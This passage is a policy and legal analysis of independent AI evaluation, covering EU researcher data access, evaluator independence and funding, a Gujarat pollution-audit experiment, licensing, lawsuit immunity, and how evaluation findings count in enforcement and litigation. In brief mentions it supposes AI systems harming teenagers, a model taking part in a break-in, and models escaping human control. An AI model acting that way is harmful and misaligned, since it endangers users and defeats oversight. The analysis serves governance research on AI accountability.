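Under the recitals, authorities may use information obtained under the AI Act to enforce the Digital Services Act, or the reverse, only if the company agrees. If an audit under the Digital Services Act showed that a social network's chatbot was harming teenagers and the company refused to let the findings be shared, the AI Office might have to request the same records itself.

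### The platform rules: a right for researchers

The Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the Commission has designated them. Article 40 lets *vetted researchers* obtain internal data from these companies. The companies do not choose or pay the researchers.

To qualify for data access, researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. They must also be able to protect the data, show that they need it to study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against those risks, and promise to publish their results free of charge. A university team could qualify, but a commercial auditor or a journalist working alone would not.

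The national regulator in the country where a platform has its EU base decides whether researchers get access to the platform's data. For many of the largest platforms, that is Ireland's media regulator. Researchers may apply through the regulator in their own country, which makes a first assessment. If the platform's regulator approves the application, it orders the platform to provide the data. The platform then has 15 days to ask for a change, but only if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information. It must propose another way to meet the request, and the regulator rules within another 15 days.

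Illinois and the FRONTIER Act lack this kind of quick procedure for resolving disputes. A company can object on trade secret grounds, but it has to offer an alternative and can't decide the matter itself. Applications for internal data became possible only on 29 October 2025, so the procedure is still new.

A second, simpler route covers data already public on the platform, such as posts and view counts. Non-profit groups can use it too, and the early enforcement concerned this route. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made the process too burdensome for researchers. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for three breaches, including obstructing researchers' access. X's terms of service had forbidden eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves.

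The case against X shows that a legal right of access can override a company's terms of service. But the fine came two years after the investigation opened. A study of an election or a new chatbot feature would have lost most of its value by then, so a mandate for AI evaluators would need a faster sanction, such as a daily penalty from the date of refusal.

Article 40 covers AI only partly. A researcher could ask for data about a chatbot built into a designated platform, but a separate chatbot is covered only if the Commission designates it too. The article also gives access only to data, not to models or test accounts. In the example of the companion chatbot and the suicidal teenager, researchers could use it to obtain the totals from real conversations but not the accounts needed to run the tests.

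### Beyond the EU

Elsewhere, governments mostly monitor models without the power to make developers cooperate. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined the laws, guidance, strategies and proposals of twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own, including the EU but not the United States or China. Outside the EU, they found no binding duty on model developers to have their models evaluated.

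Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Only 22% of all provisions were in binding law, and almost every evaluation body in the sample lacked the power to act on its findings. Binding duties usually came from older laws that a regulator was already enforcing, and applied to the businesses that use or sell AI products.

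That pattern has some advantages for everyday harms. A medical or employment regulator already knows its field and can act against a hospital or an employer without waiting for a law on models. Schwab and colleagues cite the policy analyst Anton Leicht, who argues that countries without a frontier developer should concentrate on deployment because they can't realistically constrain developers. But a hospital can't give its regulator records that only the developer holds. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the sample's most demanding duties for developers, but they would have trouble enforcing an access order against a company with no office in the country.

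Such countries might benefit from European enforcement without passing a law of their own. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement over this. One side expects developers to sell the same model everywhere but give the fuller risk documents only to European customers, since writing two sets of documents is cheap. The other side points out that the safety measures in the EU's Code apply to the model itself, and that making a different model for each market would be expensive. Both can be right, because a fault that a developer repairs after a European evaluation would also be fixed in Kenya, but a Kenyan regulator would have no right to read the evaluation.

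## Who should vet and pay the evaluators?

An evaluator that an AI company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, because the company can hire somebody else next time. An evaluator with no ties to the industry avoids that problem, but may not know where to look for faults in a frontier model, and companies will hesitate to trust it with secrets. Illinois, the Massachusetts bill and the FRONTIER Act let the company choose its evaluator, while in the EU the Commission chooses.

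The usual warnings come from finance. Before the 2008 crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities. Kalkar and colleagues describe how a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another, and how securities backed by risky mortgages received top ratings. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions in consulting fees from Enron. It ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client, as Koivula and Tlaie recount in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025).

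### What independence means

An evaluator is financially independent if its income doesn't depend on what it finds. Its personnel are independent if none of the people doing the work own shares in the company being evaluated, have close relatives who do, or hope to work there. Its method is independent if the evaluator decides for itself what to test, how to score the results and what to write.

An engineer who leaves OpenAI to test its models may not be independent of the company. Excluding such people would mean losing their knowledge of which records exist and which internal tests the staff considered weak. But AI companies often pay partly in shares, which staff usually can't sell for some time, so a damaging report could make the engineer poorer. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a simple rule that nobody evaluates a company in which they or their immediate family hold shares. Even without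 shares, the engineer might go easy on former colleagues or want the old job back.

Free computing credits are a hard case for financial independence. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. METR can't pay salaries with credits, so they are less of an inducement than a fee, but OpenAI could stop supplying them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts a resource as the evaluator's own only if the provider can't withdraw it at will. By that standard, the remedy is to require companies by law to provide computing as part of access, in an amount fixed before the work begins.

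METR also used a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. The model METR used might overlook faults that the two share, and checking a sample of its work with another company's model would help catch them.

A campaign group that wants companion chatbots banned may have no ties to the company it evaluates, but it could still pick out the worst conversations and ignore the rest. Alarming results might also bring in donations. Kalkar and colleagues allow evaluators to have opinions, as long as those opinions don't decide the finding in advance. They want each evaluator, before testing, to write down its question, its methods and the evidence it needs, and to justify any later change. If the campaign group did that, published all its results and let somebody else repeat the test, its hostility would matter much less.

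Evaluators who share the companies' outlook can be biased too. The Center for Democracy and Technology describes "much cultural or social entanglement" between current evaluators and the staff of frontier companies, who often have similar ideas about which risks matter. This bias is harder to spot than a campaigner's, and Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a good way to detect either.

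### An experiment on paying auditors

The best experimental evidence on this conflict comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although taking the measurements properly cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) infers that many auditors skipped some of the measurements.

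They worked with the state's environmental regulator to test a different system for two years. Of 473 eligible plants, they randomly placed 233 in the new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements.
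- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit. For one air pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% were. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution at plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come from better auditors joining.

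About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than plants in the old one, by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit did not rise significantly. The size of the average effect depends heavily on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. It falls to 0.11 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues cap the most extreme 1% of readings, though they have good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

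### Would it work for AI?

The experiment is strong evidence that how auditors are assigned and paid affects what they report. It doesn't show which of the four changes mattered most, because Duflo and colleagues tested them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when payment for accuracy began, which suggests this change had its own effect. A legislature that copied only the central fund might get a much smaller improvement.

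Repeat checks only work when two people can measure the same thing in the same way. An inspector can retest a chimney ten days later with the same equipment. A second evaluator could likewise rerun the 960 ChatGPT Health prompts, or recalculate a hiring tool's impact ratios, if the company kept the version that the first evaluator tested. But nobody can remeasure a judgment that a model is unlikely to escape human control. If evaluators' pay depended on matching a second evaluator's judgment on that question, they would learn to guess what the second evaluator thought.

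Random assignment also works better in a large market. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. With about five frontier developers and a handful of qualified evaluators, each company could easily guess which evaluator it would get next, and the evaluators would know one another. More companies make hiring tools and chatbots, so random assignment may suit everyday products better than frontier models.

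The greatest difference between Gujarat and Illinois may be what happens after a bad report. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. It reserved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters, and those were the plants that cleaned up. Illinois attaches no automatic penalty to a bad audit, so more honest audits there might better inform the public without changing what companies do.

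### Who should choose, and who should pay?

| Design | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed list | The company | The company | Evaluators compete to please companies |
| Assignment | A regulator | The company | Political pressure can affect the choice |
| Common fund | The fund's administrator | Companies, through a compulsory fee | It needs a new institution |
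| Public testing | The government | Taxpayers, companies or both | The government must recruit many specialists |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | The company, through its premium | It works only for harms that lead to claims |

Fathom, which promotes the licensed list, describes the work as an "independent crash test" in Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. The government, with outside experts, would decide how much risk is acceptable. A fixed standard makes leniency harder when the test is as clear as a crash test, but much of an AI evaluation depends on judgment, so a company could still look for the evaluator whose judgment it preferred. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* argues that conflict-of-interest rules don't solve this as long as developers choose their evaluators.

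If a regulator assigned the evaluators, companies couldn't shop around for them. A company could object that its evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked a necessary skill, but it couldn't choose the replacement. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can already appoint a "skilled person" to review a bank or other financial firm at that firm's expense, or let the firm make the appointment.

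Kalkar and colleagues go further and propose a common fund. Companies would pay a compulsory fee on a sliding scale, and qualified evaluators would bid for each job by submitting a test plan. The fund's administrator would check the quality of the plans before comparing their prices. It would pay the chosen evaluator after each completed stage, and evaluators would earn no more for finding faults than for finding none. The administrator would also reserve money for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto.

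The precedents cited for the fund support only part of the proposal. American companies pay compulsory fees to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which uses them to supervise auditors, but the companies still hire the auditors themselves. Drug companies' fees help fund a public agency, the Food and Drug Administration. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly. The fund may still be a good idea, but it would be fairly new.

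Frontier companies can probably afford to pay for evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that a company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for each of the largest companies. They estimate that large listed American companies already pay similar sums for financial audits. However, their proposal would start with voluntary contributions, so a company that disliked the findings could stop paying. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, has the same weakness. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, but the board needs Meta to keep adding money.

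*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing systems in high-risk American industries. Governments did more of the work themselves where risks were severe and uncertain, information was sensitive and companies' claims were expensive to check. The paper therefore recommended that public bodies be directly involved in the deepest tests of advanced models. Private auditors could handle governance, security and black-box tests under public supervision. The paper described how governments divide the work but didn't measure which division worked best.

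Another proposal relies on an insurer's self-interest instead of an evaluator's fee. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* would require developers to buy liability insurance, so that an insurer that judged a risk too leniently would lose its own money. This is a good incentive when victims know they have been harmed and can claim. But a job applicant wrongly rejected by software will probably never claim, and a large enough catastrophe could bankrupt the insurer.

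For most deployed products, having a regulator assign the evaluator looks like the best place to start. This stops companies from choosing their own evaluators without requiring a new fund, and the regulator can add repeat checks. It still requires inspectors who understand the product.

### Licences and registers

Under a licensing system, a public body checks evaluators' competence before they can do the work, while open registration accepts anyone who supplies the required information and follows rules on conduct. CIO Dive reports that California is trying both, with designated verification organizations and a register of auditors.

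Licensing should keep out some incompetent evaluators, and the government could revoke a bad evaluator's licence. But Kalkar and colleagues say that neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist yet. A licensing body that started now might reward reputation. They suggest that it begin with what it can check, such as subject expertise and documented procedures. They also suggest approving evaluators only for particular kinds of work, since an organisation that is good at assessing classroom tutors may know nothing about cyberattacks.

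Licensing auditors wasn't enough to prevent false reports in Gujarat. Auditors needed certificates that the regulator renewed every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for filing false reports. They still falsely reported nearly three in ten readings as compliant, because hardly anybody checked their work. A register of evaluators whose work is frequently rechecked could therefore be safer than a strict licence without rechecks.

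Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. Kalkar and colleagues would have such a body re-examine a random sample of evaluations, along with the most consequential ones and any that attract credible complaints. An evaluator whose conclusion lacked support would have to redo the analysis at its own expense.

### Moving between companies and evaluators

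A cooling-off period keeps people from moving straight from a company to judging it, or back again. Uuk, of the Future of Life Institute, proposed the following rules for the experts whom the European Commission appoints:

- **Before 2 August 2028:** people could come directly from AI companies, because so few others have the skills.
- **After that date:** a conflict of interest with any developer of general-purpose models in the previous 12 months would exclude an expert. For ties that ended between 12 and 36 months earlier, the Commission would consider only those with the developer under evaluation, and could still appoint the expert.
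- **At all times:** experts could have no current ties to these developers, and could not join one for 12 months after their appointment.

The European Medicines Agency is stricter and bars experts who worked in the drug industry within the previous three years. AI changes too quickly for a three-year wait. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading laboratory's model releases at about two months, so an expert who spent even one year away from the industry would miss about six releases.

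The ban on joining a company afterwards matters more than the wait beforehand, because an evaluator who hopes for a job has a reason to please the company during the work. The ban also costs the evaluator a year of an AI company's salary. Governments may have to pay people during that year if they want good candidates.

There is a severe shortage of evaluators. Stein and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff for audits. METR's team inside Anthropic and Apollo's team inside OpenAI have six people each. Several evaluators could share a job, with one responsible for the whole, so that a small organisation with one rare skill could still take part.

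### Small and non-Western evaluators

Strict requirements for evaluators can exclude the people best placed to notice a fault. Adan and colleagues examined 12 African evaluation projects and three joint tests by an international network of government AI safety institutes. African researchers often supplied languages, data and test questions, while institutions elsewhere controlled the computers and the evaluation rules. Kenya, the network's only African member, moved from labelling data to designing tasks, but the published reports don't show it running any models.

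That doesn't prove Kenya couldn't have run them, and 12 projects are a small sample. Still, an evaluator who can't run a test also can't repeat it after the company updates the model. Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, which an evaluator in San Francisco would struggle to do well. If a chatbot refuses to help scammers in English but helps them in Kiswahili, tests in English won't reveal the problem.

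Some barriers are easy to lower. Kalkar and colleagues would let a small evaluator show detailed procedures and declare its conflicts of interest instead of employing a compliance department. They would also spend part of the common fund on training and grants for newcomers. Access to secure computers matters as much, because an evaluator that can't afford to run the model has little use for a licence.

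### Should evaluators be immune from lawsuits?

The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have protected IVOs from lawsuits except over willful misconduct. The argument for immunity is that it lets evaluators report candidly. A large AI company can afford years of litigation and a non-profit can't, so even a weak lawsuit might ruin an evaluator. An evaluator that fears being sued may write that it "could not fully confirm" a filter's reliability when it means that the filter doesn't work.

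Immunity also protects careless evaluators. Suppose an evaluator tests a companion chatbot only in short conversations and reports that it responds safely to suicidal teenagers. A school relies on the report, and a pupil dies after weeks of talking to the chatbot. The evaluator was negligent but didn't intend any harm, so under the draft the family probably couldn't sue it. If the company could also use the favourable report in its own defence, the family might struggle to get compensation from anyone.

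To avoid such a gap, Brundage and colleagues want protection to depend on following established good practice. But the field has little established practice for a court to apply. A test plan written in advance would help, because a judge could at least check whether the evaluator followed it.

It would be better to treat lawsuits by companies differently from lawsuits by people harmed by evaluators. The law could stop a company from suing over an honest finding that the evaluator reached by its stated method, but still let the company sue over leaked secrets. People harmed by an evaluator's serious carelessness could still sue, up to a limit that a small evaluator could insure against. The protection from company lawsuits should also cover unlicensed evaluators, since an academic or a small charity is easier to frighten with a lawsuit than a large audit firm.

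### A few licensed firms, or many kinds of evaluator?

The main arguments for giving mandated access only to a few licensed firms are security and accountability. A licensed firm could lose its business if it leaks something. An AI company can also build a working relationship with three evaluators, but answering requests from three hundred could take up all its time.

The case for including academics, journalists and civil society is that they ask different questions from licensed firms. Uninvited researchers, for example, exposed the racial gaps in face recognition. Licensed firms will mostly test what they are paid to test, which under the FRONTIER Act means catastrophic risk. At the workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, one of Kalkar's co-authors, argued that third-party evaluators can bring more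 depth, breadth and independence than companies that evaluate themselves. Relying on a short list of firms from the same professional circle would lose some of that breadth.

A law could reserve access to model weights and unreleased models for licensed evaluators. It could open less sensitive access, such as test accounts, system instructions and a list of recent changes, to anyone with a written test plan, disclosed funding and adequate data security. A journalist or campaign group that wanted figures on real users but had no secure facilities could ask a university or the regulator to calculate the totals. The regulator could reject frivolous requests and combine similar ones, so that a company wouldn't have to answer the same question repeatedly.

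## What weight can a finding carry in enforcement?

After an evaluator reports, someone still has to act on the findings. A law can leave the regulator free to ignore them or require the company to comply with them. The table gives an example of each possible effect, from weakest to strongest. Most of the examples come from outside AI because few AI laws specify what effect findings have.

| Effect | Example | What the company can contest | Who bears the burden of proof |
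|---|---|---|---|
| Tip | Anyone can send test results to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which may ignore them | Nothing yet | Nobody |
| Report the regulator must consider | The US transport secretary must answer crash investigators' recommendations within 90 days | The substance, by sending its own evidence | Nobody, but the regulator must give reasons for refusing |
| Trigger for an investigation | The US workplace safety agency must inspect if a worker's written complaint gives it reasonable grounds to believe there is a danger | The grounds for inspecting and the extent of the inspection | The agency, but only for its grounds |
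| Admissible evidence | California's SB 813 makes an audit relevant in a lawsuit over harm from AI | Whether the court should hear the evidence, and how far to believe it | The side that sues |
| Presumption the company may rebut | EU courts must presume a product defective if an injured person shows that it broke a mandatory safety rule | The presumed defect | The company, once the presumption applies |
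| Binding determination | US health insurers must pay for a treatment if an outside medical reviewer overturns their refusal | Only what the law lets it raise in court afterwards | Usually the company, if it challenges the decision |

### Before a case begins

An evaluator can easily send a regulator a tip, but the regulator has almost no obligation to act on it. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts generally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. If the Mount Sinai researchers sent the FTC their results on ChatGPT Health and heard nothing back, they could do little about it. An evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement may not even be free to send a tip. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* argues that such agreements should not keep findings from regulators, and one clause in an access law could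 ensure that.

A duty to consider findings would be a modest improvement. When the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, sends the transport secretary a recommendation, the secretary must reply in writing. The secretary can refuse to act on it but must give reasons, which the public can read.

Congress has also barred lawyers from using the board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages. A report can therefore have a strong effect at one stage and none at another, so an AI law should specify what effect an evaluator's findings have at each stage.

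Regulators need very little evidence to start an investigation. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court let agencies demand records just to check that a company is obeying the law, as long as the demand is relevant, reasonably specific and within the agency's powers. An evaluator's report can therefore support opening an investigation even if it doesn't prove a violation and wouldn't be admissible in court.

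AI laws and bills mostly allow regulators to investigate a finding but do not require them to. This applies to referrals under the FRONTIER Act and alerts from the EU's scientific panel. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes two bills on companion chatbots, AB 2023 and SB 1119. As written in July, both would have required annual independent audits. The attorney general could have passed information from an audit to public prosecutors but would not have had to.

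If every bad finding forced an investigation, evaluators would set the regulator's priorities. The workplace safety rule is a good compromise because the agency first decides whether a complaint is reasonable, and must inspect if it is.

### Who has to prove what

In an enforcement case, the regulator normally has to prove that the company broke the law. Cen and Alur, in *Access and Evidence in AI Auditing*, compare this to a statistical test. The tester starts with an assumption, for example that the company complied, which works like a legal presumption. The tester rejects it only if the evidence against it is strong enough.

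Suppose a law allowed a medical chatbot to mishandle at most 10% of emergencies, and an evaluator found 9 failures in 60 cases, or 15%. A chatbot with a true failure rate of exactly 10% would do at least this badly in about 14% of such tests. A researcher who assumes that the company complied, and accepts only a 5% risk of a false accusation, would therefore not conclude that it broke the law. But if the company had to prove that it complied, it would lose on the same evidence.

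Civil courts don't use the 5% threshold. They usually ask what is more likely than not, so a judge might find against a company when the researcher would not. Judges also need to know which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

There is a good case for shifting the burden of proof to a company that withholds evidence. The EU's new product liability rules do this for products, including software, put on the market after 9 December 2026. If a company fails to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company shows otherwise. A US access law could likewise let a court presume that the records a company withheld from an evaluator would have supported the evaluator's finding. This presumption might deter a large company more than a small fine would.

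### Why a report can open a case and still fail at trial

Suppose a state attorney general reads the Mount Sinai study and investigates whether OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT Health. The study is reason enough to ask for OpenAI's records. But if the case reaches federal court, the attorney general can't simply hand the study to the jury as proof that the chatbot failed.

The obstacle is the rule against *hearsay*. Federal courts normally exclude a statement made outside the courtroom if a party offers it to prove that the statement is true. OpenAI's lawyers would want to ask why the clinicians classed a case as an emergency, whether a real patient would have given more detail, and which version of the product they tested. The lawyers can cross-examine on these points only if an author testifies.

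The author would also have to qualify as an expert. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side calling an expert must show that the testimony will probably help the court, rests on sufficient facts and properly applies reliable methods. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether it has passed peer review, its error rate, what standards govern its use and whether the field accepts it. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended this scrutiny to technical experts such as engineers.

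A comparison of a chatbot's triage advice with doctors' judgments has a good chance of passing. An opinion that a model is likely to escape human control would be less likely to pass, because nobody knows how often such opinions are wrong.

State courts have their own rules. Illinois courts admit an expert opinion based on a new scientific method only if the method is generally accepted in its field, and California and New York have similar standards. These standards could exclude many evaluations of frontier models, since researchers still disagree about the methods. An auditor doesn't need a new scientific method to testify that a company never ran a test it had promised. Compliance audits may therefore be easier to use in court than evaluations, although they reveal less about whether a product is safe.

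### Ways around the hearsay rule

In civil cases, federal courts can admit factual findings from an official investigation by a public office unless the other side shows that they are untrustworthy. Findings by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, might qualify. A private IVO's findings probably wouldn't, because an IVO isn't a public office. The courts can also admit records that an organisation makes as a regular part of its work. These might include the reports that the FRONTIER Act would require from IVOs every six months, but they usually don't include a report written for a lawsuit.

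The attorney general could also use the Mount Sinai study to show that OpenAI had a warning, if the company received the study in March and changed nothing until June. Using it this way isn't hearsay, because the warning matters whether or not the study was right.

A company's own statements are admissible against it too. The FRONTIER Act would make a company answer its IVO in writing, and an answer that admitted a fault could be more useful at trial than the IVO's report.

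Evaluators sometimes don't want to testify about their findings. A federal court can excuse an expert from giving evidence about a study if neither side hired the expert or requested the study, and an academic may want to be excused to avoid spending weeks with lawyers. The attorney general would then need another expert to repeat the tests, which might be impossible if the company had replaced the version tested. An access law could avoid this by requiring evaluators to testify about their findings and requiring that they be paid for their time.

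The rules are stricter in criminal cases. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors generally can't rely on a laboratory's written certificate unless the defendant can question the analyst.

### The looser rules in agency hearings

In a formal hearing before a federal agency, the same report might be enough without testimony from its author. Under 5 U.S.C. 556(d), the agency may receive any oral or documentary evidence, including hearsay, though it should exclude irrelevant and repetitive material. The side that wants the order bears the burden of proof, and the order must rest on reliable, probative and substantial evidence. The company can submit its own evidence and cross-examine witnesses as needed for a full and true account of the facts.

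*Richardson v. Perales* (1971) is the main precedent on written reports. Pedro Perales had claimed disability benefits for a back injury. Several doctors wrote reports that went against his claim but did not testify. The Supreme Court held that the reports could be substantial evidence against him, even though his own doctor testified in his favour. Perales could have summoned the other doctors to be questioned but had not. The Court also noted that the doctors were independent, had examined him personally and broadly agreed.

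An AI evaluator's report would be similarly credible if the evaluator had tested the product itself, had no stake in the result and was available for questioning. It would be more credible if a second evaluator got the same result. The comparison is imperfect because in 1971 doctors had standard ways to examine a back, and Perales was seeking a benefit rather than facing a fine.

Agencies may also be unable to use these hearings for some large fines. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the US securities regulator must go before a jury when it seeks civil penalties for fraud. The Court left agencies some room to impose other penalties themselves. But Illinois's audit law and the FRONTIER Act both rely on an attorney general to sue for fines, so their drafters should assume that evaluators will have to testify.

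### Can a private evaluator's finding bind a company?

Some private findings already bind health insurers. In *Rush Prudential HMO v. Moran* (2002), the Supreme Court upheld an Illinois law requiring insurers to pay for a treatment when an outside doctor found it medically necessary. The dispute was over whether federal benefits law overrode the Illinois law, so the Court did not decide whether a private doctor could hold that power.

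If an evaluator's finding on an AI system were binding, the decision would be fast and would be made by people who had examined the system. But far more would be at stake than with one medical bill, because the evaluator could in effect ban a product with millions of users.

Such a ban might violate the company's right to due process, which generally means notice and a fair chance to respond before the government takes away something valuable. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh what the company could lose, how likely a mistake is, how much further safeguards would help, and the burden those safeguards would place on the government. Mistakes are quite likely in evaluations for loss of control because the methods are so unsettled.

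The decision-maker must also be impartial. In *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), the Supreme Court agreed that a state board of optometrists could not hear charges against its members' competitors, because the members might gain the competitors' customers. An evaluator that also sold safety software would have a similar conflict. A prompt hearing before an impartial official would answer much of the due process objection. In an emergency, the government could act first and hold the hearing soon afterwards.

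Another objection is that a legislature can't simply hand public power to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that let the producers of most of the country's coal, together with a majority of miners, set hours and wages for everyone else in the industry. The Court objected that these private parties' interests could conflict with those of the businesses they regulated. In 1940, the Court upheld a later law under which private boards proposed coal prices and a public commission decided whether to adopt them.

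In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court applied the same distinction to a private company that helps the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) run a fund for phone and internet services. Telecommunications companies must pay into the fund, and the private company calculates figures that the FCC uses to set their contributions. The Court upheld this arrangement 6–3, finding that the FCC had kept all decision-making authority and used the company only for non-binding advice (SCOTUSblog, *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research*). It required the agency's say-so, "regardless of how freely given" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Commerce Department could therefore adopt nearly every recommendation an IVO made, as long as it had the power to refuse.

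Appeals courts disagree about what a private body may do before the agency overseeing it steps in. A 2020 law lets a private horseracing authority propose national rules on doping and track safety, and help the FTC enforce them. After *Consumers' Research*, the Sixth Circuit again upheld the law. In 2026 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that the precedent did not change its earlier ruling against the authority's enforcement powers. It reasoned, as quoted in TDN's *Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals Reverses District Court Decision on HISA*, that the authority could open investigations, subpoena evidence, search premises, impose fines and ask courts for injunctions, "all without the FTC's say-so".

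Opponents of the law have asked the Supreme Court to settle the matter. The federal government's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026) describes the authority as assisting the FTC.

Courts could use the Fifth Circuit's reasoning to strike down a right of access as well as a binding finding, since the Fifth Circuit objected to private searches and subpoenas. It would probably strike down an AI law that let evaluators demand records and fine companies for refusing. The FRONTIER Act is safer because only the attorney general can seek the fine, and a judge decides whether to impose it. State laws face similar limits under state constitutions. In 1997, for example, the Texas Supreme Court struck down the powers of a private foundation that taxed cotton growers to get rid of boll weevils.

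The safest design is for an evaluator to recommend a correction and the regulator to order it after hearing the company. But an agency with too few specialists might approve whatever the evaluator recommends. That might satisfy the courts, but it would leave the company without a real review. Requiring the agency to answer the company's main objections in writing would make automatic approval harder.

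### Should a favourable finding protect the company?

Some proposals would use findings to shield companies from lawsuits by people their products have harmed. California's SB 813 began as one of these proposals. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2025) contains the version of 26 March 2025, the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the version of 1 May, and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) contains the text that the governor signed in September 2026. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* offers companies stronger protection than the 1 May version of California's bill.

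| Text | What a certificate or audit does | What an injured person must do to win |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813, 26 March 2025 | Gives "an affirmative defense to liability" | Show intentional misconduct |
| SB 813, 1 May 2025 | Creates a presumption that the developer took reasonable care | Introduce evidence that the court finds contrary to the presumption, then prove the case |
| SB 813, as enacted | Is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action" | Prove the case in the ordinary way |
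| Ohio HB 628, as introduced | Creates "a rebuttable presumption against liability" | Prove, by clear and convincing evidence, listed misconduct that caused the injury |

Clear and convincing evidence is a much higher standard than the usual one in civil cases. Ohio's bill lists recklessness as misconduct, but not ordinary carelessness. It also lists misleading the IVO, hiding newly discovered risks from it and failing to make the corrections it prescribes.

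Suppose again that an evaluator tested a companion chatbot only in short conversations, and that a teenager died after talking to it for weeks. The company was careless in not testing long conversations itself, but it hid nothing from the evaluator. Under California's first version, the family would lose. Under the second, evidence of the missing tests could overcome the presumption. Under Ohio's bill, the family would probably lose if the IVO had verified the chatbot for suicide risk. Under the law California enacted, the company could tell the jury about the audit, and the family could explain what the auditor had left out.

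The Ohio bill's protection covers only the risks the IVO checked, and only while the verification is in force. The attorney general must normally revoke an IVO's licence if a product it verified causes a material harm of the kind the IVO was meant to prevent. This gives IVOs a reason to be careful but might also discourage them from verifying any product with millions of users. The bill had committee hearings in March 2026 (Ohio House of Representatives, *House Bill 628*) and will lapse if legislators don't pass it before their session ends this month.

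### The argument from incentives

Supporters of a shield say it gives companies a reason to accept scrutiny they could otherwise refuse. The findings in the first version of SB 813 state that lower litigation risk encourages investment and promotes "heightened care". Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* presents the bill as a way to reward early action instead of relying on lawsuits. In Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), Fathom, the group behind both states' proposals, describes a similar exchange in which a company would meet a higher standard of care than the industry norm and face less legal risk in return. Fathom's co-founder, Andrew Freedman, acknowledges that some risk would remain.

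Limiting the use of findings in lawsuits makes sense for a voluntary scheme, because a company gains little from inviting an evaluator who might find evidence for somebody else's case. But a law that requires access doesn't have to offer that protection to get the company's consent.

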